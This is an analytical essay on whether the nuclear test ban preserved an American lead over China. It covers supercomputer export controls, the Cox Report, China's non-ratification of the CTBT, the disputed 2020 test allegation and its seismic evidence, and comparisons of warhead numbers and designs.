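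In June 1997 the Commerce Department put CAEP on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The entry also names IAPCM and a high-power laser laboratory in Shanghai. But the system relied on the seller knowing who the buyer was. In December 1996 a Hong Kong dealer had sold a Sun Microsystems computer that was supposedly for scientific use and went to an institute in Changsha. When American officials asked about it, China's trade ministry said the institute did not exist and the real buyer was a company with military ties. Sun got the computer back in November 1997.

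Sales grew quickly under the new rules. American companies exported 23 machines of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to China without a licence in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and gave notice of another 434 in the first nine months of 1998. Adding 23 machines sold under licence, China may have received 603 in all. Their nominal combined speed was at least 1.2 million MTOPS, but they belonged to many different buyers and could not work as one computer. The two fastest that the US government licensed, in 1998, ran at 11,000 to 12,800 MTOPS. The American weapons laboratories were then aiming for a machine about 8,000 times as fast.

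### The Cox Report on simulation under a test ban

These sales figures come from the select committee of the United States House of Representatives that accused China of theft. Its findings are known as the Cox Report, after its chairman, the Republican congressman Christopher Cox. The report's computer chapter, *High Performance Computers*, contains an American version of the argument that a test ban favours whoever has tested most. It cites the Energy Department's judgement that if China kept to the CTBT, its need for fast computers in weapons work would be "greater than that of any other nation".

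The chapter estimates how much computing a state needs for advanced and ageing weapons, depending on its test data. A state that has run fewer tests has more gaps in its science, so its designers have to run more calculations, in more detail, to explore what might go wrong. The committee thought that a full three-dimensional model of a nuclear explosion required at least a million MTOPS.

| Test data for the weapon | Computing needed (MTOPS) | States in this position |
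|---|---|---|
| Full | 400 to 10,000 | United States, Russia, Britain, France |
| Some | 4,000 to 1,000,000 | China, for some weapons |
| None | More than 1,000,000 | China, for others |

A note to the original table adds that China would move up to the first row if it had obtained American or Russian test codes. The ban therefore raised the computing power needed by a state that had tested little by as much as a hundred times, and one of that state's rivals controlled much of the supply. This was a serious disadvantage in 1999, when the fastest machines China had bought from the United States were about 80 times too slow for a full three-dimensional model.

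The committee wrote that the further a simulation departs from an actual test, the less confidence the result deserves. A faster computer therefore may not make up for missing tests, although a reader might infer from the table that it can.

The committee had weaker evidence for what China was doing. It judged that China "has been using" fast computers for nuclear weapons work, but elsewhere in the chapter it called this "almost certain" for American machines. It admitted that there was little information on how China used them and that a warhead can be designed without such a computer. According to Hecker, *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford assessment (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), found that some important facts in the wider report were wrong and several conclusions unwarranted. An official American panel under Admiral David Jeremiah did conclude that China had obtained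 secret warhead information by spying, but thought China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

### China's reply

China's State Council Information Office published a long rebuttal, *Facts Speak Louder Than Words and Lies Will Collapse by Themselves*, on 15 July 1999. Its chapter on computers, *Thought Running Counter to Historical Trend*, says that China bought American machines through normal commercial channels and for peaceful purposes, citing a Cray supercomputer that China's weather service imported in 1995. The chapter also dismisses the American limit of 2,000 MTOPS, saying that computers made in China "far" exceeded it.

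In the late 1990s China could assemble a supercomputer, but it could not yet make the chips for a fast one. The Galaxy III, which China unveiled in 1997, ran at about 10,000 MTOPS on processors from the West. The Cox committee thought that Chinese software lagged further behind than the hardware.

The two governments also disagreed about inspections. They had agreed in June 1998 that American officials could ask to check where exported goods had ended up, though a visit could not show what a computer was calculating. The committee counted one completed check on a computer by mid-November. China said it had received seven requests within six months and arranged six visits. Both figures may be right, since they cover different periods and the agreement applied to all exports, not just computers.

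The committee had also accused China of acquiring three American computer codes for weapons work. Another chapter of the rebuttal, *Sensational Lies*, answers that engineers worldwide use these codes to design reactors and radiation shielding, and that China got at least one of them free from the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a good answer to the charge of theft, but the chapter goes too far in adding that the codes had "nothing to do" with warhead design, which also involves calculating how neutrons move through matter.

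The committee had treated it as suspicious that China had mastered advanced warheads with 45 tests when the United States had needed more than 1,000. The Information Office replied that this underestimated the creativity of Chinese scientists, and called it racial discrimination. When negotiating the test ban, Chinese experts had cited the same difference as a reason to allow China more tests. Now their government argued that a small number had been enough. The government had an obvious motive to say this, and the negotiators had a motive to stress the gap, so neither statement settles how much the difference mattered.

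The rebuttal does not address the Energy Department's point that a test ban would make China more dependent on computers. If the Chinese government thought that the United States was using the ban and its export controls together to hold China back, the rebuttal was a good opportunity to say so. The government complained only that the controls hurt trade and went against the tide of history.

### From American chips to Chinese ones

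The National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, was China's leading builder of supercomputers and had received help from American companies. The Wisconsin Project's *What China Didn't Need to Steal* lists it among the Chinese military organisations to which the US government had approved exports of American equipment. In 2013 the university's Tianhe-2, which ran on Intel processors, became the fastest computer in the world.

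Washington then tried to cut off the supply. In February 2015 the Commerce Department added the university and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List. It said that Tianhe-2 and the earlier Tianhe-1A were believed to be used in "nuclear explosive activities". Intel confirmed in April that the government had refused it a licence to ship processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2.

The refusal did China little harm. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, ranked first in the world using processors designed in China. The university later upgraded Tianhe-2 with a chip of its own. Chinese engineers had begun work on such processors years before 2015, but the refusal gave the government another reason to stop relying on Intel. The Commerce Department listed more Chinese supercomputer makers in 2019 and again in 2021, when it named seven organisations and cited work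 for the military and for weapons of mass destruction.

CAEP itself continued to get American chips, although it had been on the Entity List since 1997. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023, from procurement documents, that the academy had bought Intel and Nvidia products at least a dozen times in two and a half years. These were mass-produced chips that Chinese resellers had in stock. Such purchases were too small to fill a large supercomputer, but they show how hard it is to keep a common product from one customer when everyone else in the country can buy it.

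Meanwhile, ordinary progress in computing had made the limits of the 1990s obsolete. The Cox committee considered a million MTOPS, or a trillion operations a second, the threshold for three-dimensional weapons models. A single high-end processor for scientific computing now exceeds that many times over.

LineShine, the Chinese machine that overtook El Capitan in June 2026, still leads the world ranking, but this does not prove that Chinese weapons designers have more computing power than American ones. The ranking compares speed on one standard mathematical problem, includes only machines whose owners submit a result, and does not record who can use them. Hecker judges that CAEP "may be close in raw computer power", but he thinks the Americans still lead in connecting experiments with well-tested codes.

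### Lasers and other experiments

China's work on laser fusion is older than the test ban. According to China's State Council Information Office, the physicist Wang Ganchang proposed laser fusion in 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test, and Chinese scientists first detected a neutron from a laser experiment in 1973. In the mid-1970s a group under Yu Min, who later signed the 1986 appeal for faster testing, developed a method in which the laser heats the inside of a small metal case and the resulting X-rays squeeze the fuel. NIF uses the same method, which resembles the way the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon sets off the second. The Information Office gave this history to argue that China had no need to steal, but it also shows that some of China's best warhead designers were working on laboratory fusion two decades before China stopped testing.

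China's lasers have remained smaller than the American NIF. CAEP's Shenguang-III at Mianyang, completed in 2015, delivers about 180 kilojoules, less than a tenth of the laser energy in NIF's record shot. Hecker says China has apparently not yet built a laser of NIF's class, though he cites reports of a new one under construction that may be more powerful. CAEP also has X-ray machines like DARHT at Los Alamos, and a facility that uses huge pulses of electric current to produce extreme pressures. Hecker, who saw primitive buildings in the hills in 1994, now calls China "functionally competitive" in most stewardship technology.

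CAEP has also invested in people. It now employs about 23,000, and its graduate school had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. Hecker believes the school is partly meant to preserve the unwritten knowledge of designers who had seen real tests. American planners also worried about losing such knowledge in 1993.

### The missing tests

China could catch up in all these things by spending money and training scientists, but it could not add to its test archive after its last test in July 1996. Even if the double explosion of June 1996 counts as two tests, as Zhang argues, the total number of tests rises only to 46.

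The quality of China's test records matters as well as their number, and the evidence on quality is mixed. Medalia thought that China, with so few tests, had tried to get as much data as possible from each. He added that by the 1990s, instruments small enough for a single vertical shaft probably delivered more data than several tunnels full of older equipment. If so, China's best records are of its newest warheads, which are the ones it most needs to maintain. But Hecker writes that the Americans used much more sophisticated instruments, and he regards the shortage of data from well-instrumented tests as the greatest limitation of China's programme. He thinks China will find it "difficult, if not impossible" to field warheads much more sophisticated than those it tested in the 1990s.

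Another country's test data could fill part of the gap. The Cox committee wrote that American test data would greatly reduce the computing power China needed, and feared that China would seek it for this reason. Nobody has shown publicly that China obtained this data. China did get warhead details by spying, but according to Hecker, it is not clear from public information how much even those helped its designers.

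The claim that simulation keeps up the American lead was therefore strongest in the 1990s, when the United States had the computers and the test data and could restrict China's access to the computers. Now that China builds its own supercomputers, any American advantage in simulation has to come mainly from the test data and experience in using them. Those data come from explosions before the ban, so most of what remains of the claim about simulation is the claim that the ban froze an existing lead.

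## Why has China not ratified the treaty, and where does the ban stand now?

China signed the CTBT in September 1996 but has still not ratified it. In its official account of the treaty, the Chinese government gives no reason for the delay, so most explanations are inferences by outsiders. One possible explanation is that China still fears the ban would freeze the American lead, which would give it a motive to keep the ban from becoming permanent.

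### What the Chinese government says

China's latest official account is in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs report that China submitted in April 2026 to the conference reviewing the NPT. The ministry wrote that China "firmly supports" the CTBT's aims, wants it to enter into force early, has kept its testing moratorium throughout, and has done nothing contrary to the treaty. It also reported "significant progress" in preparing to carry out the treaty at home, but did not describe what remains to be done or give a date for ratification. It did not explain why China has yet to ratify, although China is one of nine countries whose ratification is still needed for the treaty to enter into force.

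China does give the treaty practical support. Since 2020 it has been the second largest contributor to the budget of the treaty's organisation. It also committed to building 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory for radioactive samples. By April 2026 it had completed the laboratory and ten of the stations, six of which were certified, and was still choosing a site for the last station, in Beijing. But in 2020 the US State Department complained that China was blocking the organisation's access to its seismic sensors, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' analysis *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*.

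The ministry presents China's small number of tests, the fewest of the five nuclear-weapon states, as proof of restraint. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article for the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary, does the same. In 1993, Chinese experts cited the same small number as a grievance. In its paragraphs on the treaty, the ministry does not complain that the ban favours the United States. This omission is weak evidence that the complaint has died out, because making it would have undercut the ministry's claim to support the treaty.

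### The National People's Congress

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, must approve the treaty. Little is publicly known about its progress there, and the ministry's 2026 account of the treaty does not mention the congress.

Sha Zukang, China's former chief negotiator, discussed why China's congress "hesitates to ratify" the treaty in the 2014 article in which he accused Washington of seeking superiority. He wrote that he personally thought American behaviour was the reason, and that China "would definitely follow" if the United States ratified.

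Sha knew the Foreign Ministry's thinking well, but he was no longer negotiating for China and offered this as his own opinion. He also belonged to a group of eminent persons campaigning for the treaty to enter into force, so he had reason to tell American readers that its progress depended on their country. His phrase about the congress probably should not be taken literally, because the congress does not normally defy the Communist Party's leaders. Any hesitation is most likely the leaders' own.

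### What Washington and Moscow did

The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. Ratification needed 67 votes. President George W. Bush's administration then announced that it would not seek ratification. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but never brought the treaty to a vote.

The dates fit Sha's explanation but do not prove it. China could have ratified in the three years before the Senate's vote, as Britain and France did in 1998. But the United States had not ratified then either, so a government determined to ratify only after the United States did would also have waited.

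Russia ratified in 2000, a few months after the Senate's vote, so the American refusal did not stop every rival from ratifying first. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, which President Putin presented as matching the American position. Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental groups, calls the withdrawal "cynical". The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in September 2026 that the Russian government still blames the United States for keeping the treaty out of force. Russia remains a signatory, so it has the same duty not to test as China and the United States.

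Russia's experience probably made early ratification look less attractive in Beijing. For 23 years Russia had ratified the treaty and the United States had not, and the US Senate never reconsidered it. But Russia also showed that a state can withdraw its ratification with few consequences, so Chinese leaders would not have to see ratification as irreversible.

### Three explanations for the delay

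Sha's explanation, that China is waiting for the United States to ratify, has the most direct support. It also fits China's insistence during the negotiations that the treaty should not bind it fully until every state able to test had joined. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi 2026), an analysis for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, describes a long-standing expectation that American ratification would lead the other holdouts to ratify one after another.

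Nobody has been able to test this explanation. China can promise to follow the United States without having to act on the promise while the treaty has no realistic prospect of getting 67 votes in the Senate. China also wanted India bound by the treaty, and India has not signed it, so Chinese leaders could respond to an American ratification by waiting for India.

A second possibility is that China wants to keep the option to test. In November 2025 The Washington Post reported new tunnels, vertical shafts and support buildings at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang. Independent experts who studied the satellite images thought the work was consistent with preparing for possible underground explosions, according to a summary by WTMA, an American radio station. But the treaty permits preparations, and the United States also keeps its Nevada site ready. The construction shows that China wants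 to be able to test, but not that it has decided to.

Ratifying would not legally take this option away. If China ratified, the treaty would still lack eight of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. Even once it was in force, Article IX would let any member leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. By staying out, China mainly keeps its political freedom, since breaking or leaving a ratified treaty does a state more political damage. Staying out also helps keep international inspectors away from Lop Nur. China worried during the negotiations that other states would abuse inspections, so it could want to keep inspectors out even if it had no wish to test.

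The remaining explanation is that Chinese leaders still believe the ban froze the American lead. Some insiders held this view after 1996, including Sha himself and the weapons scientist whom Kulacki heard in Beijing in 2002. But if China has kept its word not to test, its designers have had no new explosions since 1996, so ratifying would not deprive them of any more data. The belief gives China a reason to delay only if its leaders think they may test again one day, or if they hope to get something in return for ratifying.

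In the first case, the freeze claim is a motive for keeping the option to test, so the two explanations are the same. The second case is harder to judge. The United States has not taken two of the steps Sun Xiangli recommended in 1997 to ease China's concerns. It has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2002 it left the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Chinese leaders therefore have grounds for thinking they have already given up enough, whatever they believe about computers and test data.

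The current evidence best supports the explanation that China is waiting for Washington, and a wish to keep its options open probably contributes. The two motives are hard to separate because either would lead China to praise the treaty, announce no tests and not ratify, as it has done. The table lists evidence that could separate them.

| Possible evidence | If China is waiting for Washington | If China wants to keep the option to test | If China still believes the freeze claim |
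|---|---|---|---|
| The United States ratifies | China follows soon afterwards | China finds new conditions, such as Indian membership | China asks for compensation, such as deeper American cuts or limits on laboratory work |
| Chinese records on the treaty become public | Diplomats advise against going first | The armed forces ask to keep Lop Nur usable | CAEP cites the gap in past tests |
| The United States offers mutual visits to test sites | China has little reason to refuse | China refuses, or restricts what visitors may see | No clear prediction |

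American ratification would be the most informative, but it is very unlikely soon. Chinese records may stay closed for decades. Of the three, only site visits are now under discussion, because the United States has accused China of testing in secret.

### President Trump's call for tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had instructed the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in their podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the department does not test nuclear weapons. The Energy Department does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile flights, and statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

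In a television interview a few days later, Trump suggested that he meant explosive tests. He said that Russia and China were testing deep underground, where people could not tell exactly what was happening, and that "we're gonna test also". TWZ reported the remarks in *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, reacted quickly, proposing that preparations begin and saying that Russia could test at short notice at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Osugi fears a chain of such reactions, with one power after another testing instead of ratifying the treaty.

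### The accusation about June 2020

On 6 February 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of carrying out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden the tests by muffling the explosions underground and was preparing for tests with the force of hundreds of tons of TNT. Eleven days later, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said the 2020 explosion occurred at 9:18 a.m. Greenwich time and had a seismic magnitude of 2.75.

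The State Department had already voiced suspicion in August 2019, when it wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", wording that could also cover work the treaty allows. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, considers DiNanno's speech the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory.

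Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the charge "completely groundless" on 11 February and said the United States was inventing a pretext for resuming its own tests. He urged Washington to renew the five powers' commitment to the moratorium.

American officials have used the accusation in this way. DiNanno brought up Trump's announcement immediately before describing the alleged Chinese tests. In August 2026, Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese testing justified American preparations to resume explosive tests, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026). Their use of the accusation is a reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show that the accusation is false.

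### What the monitors found

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBT's organisation in Vienna, said on 6 February that its monitoring network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On 17 February, Floyd (2026) reported that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time in question, and that the organisation could not determine their cause with confidence.

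Osugi finds the change unexplained and suspects that the American government had been in touch with the organisation. The wording allows a simpler explanation, which is that Floyd's two statements could both be true. His first responded to reports of tests in the hundreds of tons, and his second concerned the exact minute that Yeaw had named. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these two events were far smaller.

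In October 2025, Floyd had responded to talk of renewed testing by saying that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion" on the planet (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2025). He promised too much. The network can detect the full-sized explosions that a state would need to prove a new strategic warhead, but it can miss the very small ones at issue here.

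NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, examined the signal independently and estimated its force at 3 to 15 tons. The waves that compress the ground were strong compared with those that shake it sideways, a pattern that explosions often produce. But earthquakes can show the same pattern when only one good station records them, and this signal came from a single station in Kazakhstan. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

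The 12-second gap is no more conclusive. An underground explosion can leave a cavity that soon collapses and produces a second jolt, but earthquakes also come in pairs, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). Floyd placed the two events about 60 kilometres apart, both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. If accurate, these positions would rule out a collapse, which has to happen where the explosion did. But with so little data, they could be badly wrong.

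Small signals are also common in the area. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the seismologist Kitov (2026) reprocessed the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method, which compares the shapes of new signals with those of earlier ones from the same places. He found 30 probable events across a region several hundred kilometres wide, including 12 on 22 June. The routine analysis had missed most of the 30. Twenty fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial work, and 9:18 is within those hours. The method is automatic, and analysts have not confirmed the events individually. The result makes a small tremor on that date look much less remarkable, though it does not identify what happened at 9:18.

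Other evidence has added little. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images from March 2020 with others taken three days after the alleged test and saw no significant change around the northern tunnels. They note, however, that the site is large and that an underground test might leave no visible sign. Radioactive traces would be the most direct proof, but by March 2026 nobody had announced finding any. The National Research Council judged in 2012 that a state trying to muffle an explosion could not be sure how well the muffling would work, so a secret test would carry considerable risk.

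The public evidence therefore fits a very small nuclear explosion, but it also fits an earthquake or ordinary blasting. American intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but until they release it, the accusation remains unproven.

If the accusation is true, China's reason for testing would matter a good deal. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China may have wanted to check a warhead's safety, improve its designs, or learn how another country's hidden test would look on Chinese instruments. They also suggest that a safety experiment may have released nuclear energy by accident. Of these explanations, only the wish for better designs would suggest that Chinese scientists still feel held back by their short test record. Liang adds that an explosion just above the permitted threshold would be useful mainly for checking safety, answering some questions about computer codes and proving certain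 simple weapons. Even so, it would have given CAEP its first new test data since 1996.

The treaty has procedures for this kind of dispute. If it were in force, the United States could ask China for clarification, directly or through the organisation, and then request an inspection. Inspectors would search the ground near the suspected explosion for evidence. They would need to arrive soon after the event, because many radioactive traces fade within weeks or months. The United States made this accusation more than five years afterwards.

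### Confidential talks and a detection experiment

In September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had been quietly talking to China about its growing arsenal and doubts over its compliance with the test ban. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes the report. According to the journalist Jack Williams (2026), in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, the two sides met on the sidelines of larger meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, where the Americans asked China to answer the allegations. The news came out on the day President Xi visited the White House. China's reply is not public.

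Holding the talks at all was a change. In July 2024, China had broken off earlier discussions on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

On 30 September the NNSA set off conventional explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site, together with tracers that instruments can follow. It wanted to get better at detecting muffled explosions of the kind that Washington says China carried out in 2020. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the Energy Department said it would use the data to check its scientific models and improve its detection software. The experiment may help to identify a future test, but it also suggests that American scientists think they could get better at recognising one.

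A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pushing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. Non-governmental experts proposed similar measures for the test sites in 2005, and some governments dismissed them as premature, as Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told diplomats at the United Nations on 9 October. Visits could take place without the treaty being in force. They could not settle what happened in 2020, but regular access would make it harder for either country to test in secret.

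Rodgers and Bermudez also want visits, and want the five powers to agree on a definition of a nuclear test. If the administration insists on testing, they would accept an agreement that permits very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. This would abandon the zero-yield rule that China wanted in the 1990s. But other delegations in Geneva had expected China to prefer a limit of about 500 tons, so Chinese designers might now find such an agreement tempting.

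When Kimball spoke in October, the United States had threatened to resume explosive testing but had not done so. He expected strong opposition from Congress and the public if Trump tried to carry out the threat, and thought other countries would probably follow with tests of their own.

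## Did the ban preserve the American lead?

In the 1990s, Chinese weapons scientists complained that a nuclear test ban would keep the United States ahead. American analysts who oppose new tests often argue that China would gain more from them than the United States would, which implies that thirty years without tests have preserved some American lead. Since 1996 the United States has lost most of its lead in the number of warheads, and China has become much better able to deter an American attack. The United States has kept more of its lead in scientists' knowledge of how weapons behave. How the quality of the two countries' warhead designs compares is in dispute.

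### The number of warheads

The United States had about 11,000 warheads in its military stockpile in 1996, according to figures its government later declassified. China has never published its total, but it probably had around 200. The Federation of American Scientists gave that figure in an older profile of China's forces, and the Pentagon's estimate was still in the "low-200s" in 2020. The 2026 estimates below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep up to date. These estimates exclude retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

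| Year | United States | China | American warheads for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | about 11,000 | about 200 | about 50 |
| 2020 | 3,750 | low 200s | about 17 |
| 2026 | about 3,700 | about 620 | about 6 |

American cuts and China's build-up narrowed the gap about equally, each reducing the ratio of American to Chinese warheads to roughly a third of what it had been. Chen Xueyin was therefore wrong about warhead numbers, which he had in mind when he told American visitors in 1993 that a ban could "only freeze" the situation.

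A test ban does not stop a state from building more warheads of a design it has already tested. The National Research Council made this point in 2012, when China had between 50 and 75 intercontinental missiles and was already expanding its forces. The history of China's arsenal also suggests that testing has little to do with its size. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). China was free to test throughout that decade, but its arsenal stayed small. The arsenal tripled after 2020, more than two decades after China's last acknowledged test.

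Money and politics explain the change better. In *The Bomb is Back*, a review of recent books on China's programme, Zhao (2026) argues that China kept a small arsenal mainly because it was poor. Mao saw little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Deng Xiaoping put economic growth first and told the armed forces to be patient. Xi Jinping has the money and, in Zhao's account, believes a stronger arsenal will stabilise relations with the United States.

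The main physical limit on China's arsenal is nuclear material. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium available for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think this is enough for roughly 1,000 warheads, the number the Pentagon expects China to pass by 2030. The Pentagon reported that production slowed in 2024. It no longer repeats its forecast of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which would still be less than half the present American stockpile.

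The test ban may indirectly limit how many warheads China can build. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, points out that new tests could help China get more explosive force from its limited nuclear material, and so arm more missiles. But China can also make more material. By some estimates, two fast reactors it is building could produce over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, although China says they are for civilian use.

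Some American estimates go much higher. *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a projection of 6,328 to 8,260 Chinese warheads by 2035. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research group that favours stronger American nuclear forces. He concedes that the projection depends on China having enough material. Nine years of output from the two reactors would only about double China's known plutonium, so the projection requires large stocks or factories that nobody has publicly identified.

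### The quality of the designs

Schneider's main argument is that the end of American testing in 1992 froze the performance of American weapons. Since then, the United States has not increased the explosive force it gets from each kilogram of warhead, and it has developed no advanced weapons with specially tailored effects. In the same period, he argues, China moved from clear inferiority to at least near parity.

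Since 1992, the United States has mostly refurbished and adapted old warhead designs, but the test ban was only one reason. According to the National Research Council, the United States studied more advanced weapons while it was still testing but did not develop them, mainly because the armed forces never established a need for them.

Schneider's evidence weakens China's complaint about simulation, although he wants the United States to test again and did not set out to answer that complaint. If American weapons have not improved since 1992, supercomputers and lasers have helped the United States keep its old nuclear explosives but not yet develop better ones.

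Schneider relies mostly on Zhang for China's progress. Zhang's history of the Chinese programme describes two advanced warheads developed by 1996. Both use *boosting*, in which a little hydrogen gas inside the first stage makes it more powerful, so designers can make it smaller. The "535", which China tested in 1992, weighed 210 kilograms and had an explosive yield of 425 kilotons. The second warhead, which Zhang calls the "5×5" because its real name is unknown, was developed between 1992 and 1996. It weighed 95 kilograms and had a yield of 95 kilotons. Schneider reports that Zhang considers the 535 about 80 per cent as efficient as the W88, the most advanced American submarine warhead, and the 5×5 about 90 per cent as efficient as the W76.

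These figures put China well ahead of most outside estimates. An earlier American estimate was that Chinese warheads of about 1990 weighed around 500 kilograms. In *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* (2025), Zhang concludes that China could put several warheads on more of its missiles than experts had believed. Kristensen and colleagues accept that the 535 now arms the DF-31 family of mobile missiles, and think either warhead could fit China's newest land-based and submarine missiles.

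Nobody outside China can check the exact weights. But Reed, who used different Chinese sources, had already concluded in 2008 that China had reached parity with the West in warhead design. His list of tests includes an explosion of about 420 kilotons on 21 May 1992, which fits Zhang's figure for the 535. His notes connect that test with an older device, however, so the match could be a coincidence.

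If the May 1992 explosion was the 535, China tested that design four months before the last American test. The 5×5 came from the following four years, when China was still testing but the United States was not. China had therefore finished or nearly finished both designs before its own tests ended. Zhang's history is good evidence that the American lead in design was already narrow when the ban began, but it stops in 1996, so it is not evidence that China has caught up since.

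Schneider's evidence for progress after 1996 is weaker. He says that in 2017 the Chinese missile force disclosed three possible loads for the DF-41, China's largest mobile missile, but his source is a thread on an internet forum about the Chinese military. The table compares those claims with Zhang's figures.

| Warhead | Weight (kg) | Force (kilotons) | Kilotons per kg | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
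| 535 | 210 | 425 | 2.0 | Zhang's history |
| 5×5 | 95 | 95 | 1.0 | Zhang's history |
| DF-41, single warhead | 1,600 | 5,500 | 3.4 | Internet forum |
| DF-41, one of six | 250 | 650 | 2.6 | Internet forum |
| DF-41, one of ten | 165 | 150 | 0.9 | Internet forum |

Heavier warheads usually produce more explosive yield per kilogram, so only warheads of similar weight are worth comparing. The 250-kilogram warhead would be a real improvement on the 535 warhead, but the 165-kilogram warhead would be slightly less efficient than the lighter 5×5, which is hard to reconcile with decades of rapid progress.

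Schneider attributes China's later improvement to secret nuclear tests, but this allegation is disputed. American officials have dated only one of the alleged tests, to June 2020, and the public evidence for it is inconclusive. Schneider quotes a 1995 finding by JASON, the US government's scientific advisers, that explosions of up to 500 tons would let designers study how boosting begins. According to Zhang, the first Chinese test to demonstrate boosting had a force of only 420 tons. But the National Research Council judged that China would need several multi-kiloton tests before it could deploy a strategic weapon that went beyond its test experience.

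A small explosion can show that a boosted first stage starts to work, but not that the stage will set off the rest of the warhead. China followed its successful 420-ton test with much larger ones. If China has secretly tested at hundreds of tons, it may have learned something valuable, but probably not enough to be confident in a completely new long-range warhead.

Spying could also have improved Chinese designs without test explosions. Schneider suspects that the 535 and the 5×5 are Chinese adaptations of the two American submarine warheads, but Zhang largely denies that China gained much from espionage. The Wisconsin Project (1999) reported that American analysts believed China had tested a warhead similar to the W88 in the mid-1990s. If stolen information helped, it helped with designs China finished before it stopped testing.

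China can still adapt its existing warheads. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China was probably seeking weapons of less than 10 kilotons. Kristensen and colleagues point out that China could get one by disabling the second stage of an existing warhead, as the United States did with its W76-2. They think significantly different designs would probably need new tests. The ban therefore seems to keep both countries close to the designs they had tested by the 1990s.

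### Knowledge of how weapons behave

The case that the United States has kept its lead is strongest for knowledge. Its archive of test data is still much larger than China's, because neither country has held a nuclear test since 1996, unless China has done so in secret. Acton (2025) writes in *Trump Has an Out on Nuclear Testing. He Should Take It* that American weapons scientists "almost certainly" understand the physics better than their Russian and Chinese counterparts. The Hoover Institution analysis calls American test experience an "enduring advantage".

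American knowledge of nuclear weapons has also grown under the ban. In 2012 the National Research Council found that the United States was better able to maintain its weapons without tests than a similar expert committee had expected ten years earlier. This supports the modest version of the simulation claim, that the leading country can use computing and experiments to keep learning about the weapons it already has.

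China has been learning too. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, says that Russia and China lack equipment comparable to America's for studying weapons without explosions. This is probably out of date for China, judging by Siegfried Hecker's account of its laboratories.

The gap in knowledge is smaller than the difference in the number of tests suggests, partly because China learned a great deal from few explosions. Reed calculates that China went from its first atomic bomb to a full thermonuclear weapon in 32 months, compared with 86 months for the United States. China set off only four devices before its first two-stage experiment, while the Americans and Soviets needed dozens. As a late starter, China already knew that such a weapon was possible, and foreign publications and intelligence probably helped too.

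Hecker thinks that China lacks good test data. But Danny Stillman, whose visits Reed relied on, thought in 1990 that the instruments at China's test site were at least as good as American ones. Stillman saw what his hosts chose to show him, and Reed suspects that the hosts wanted foreign scientists to respect their work.

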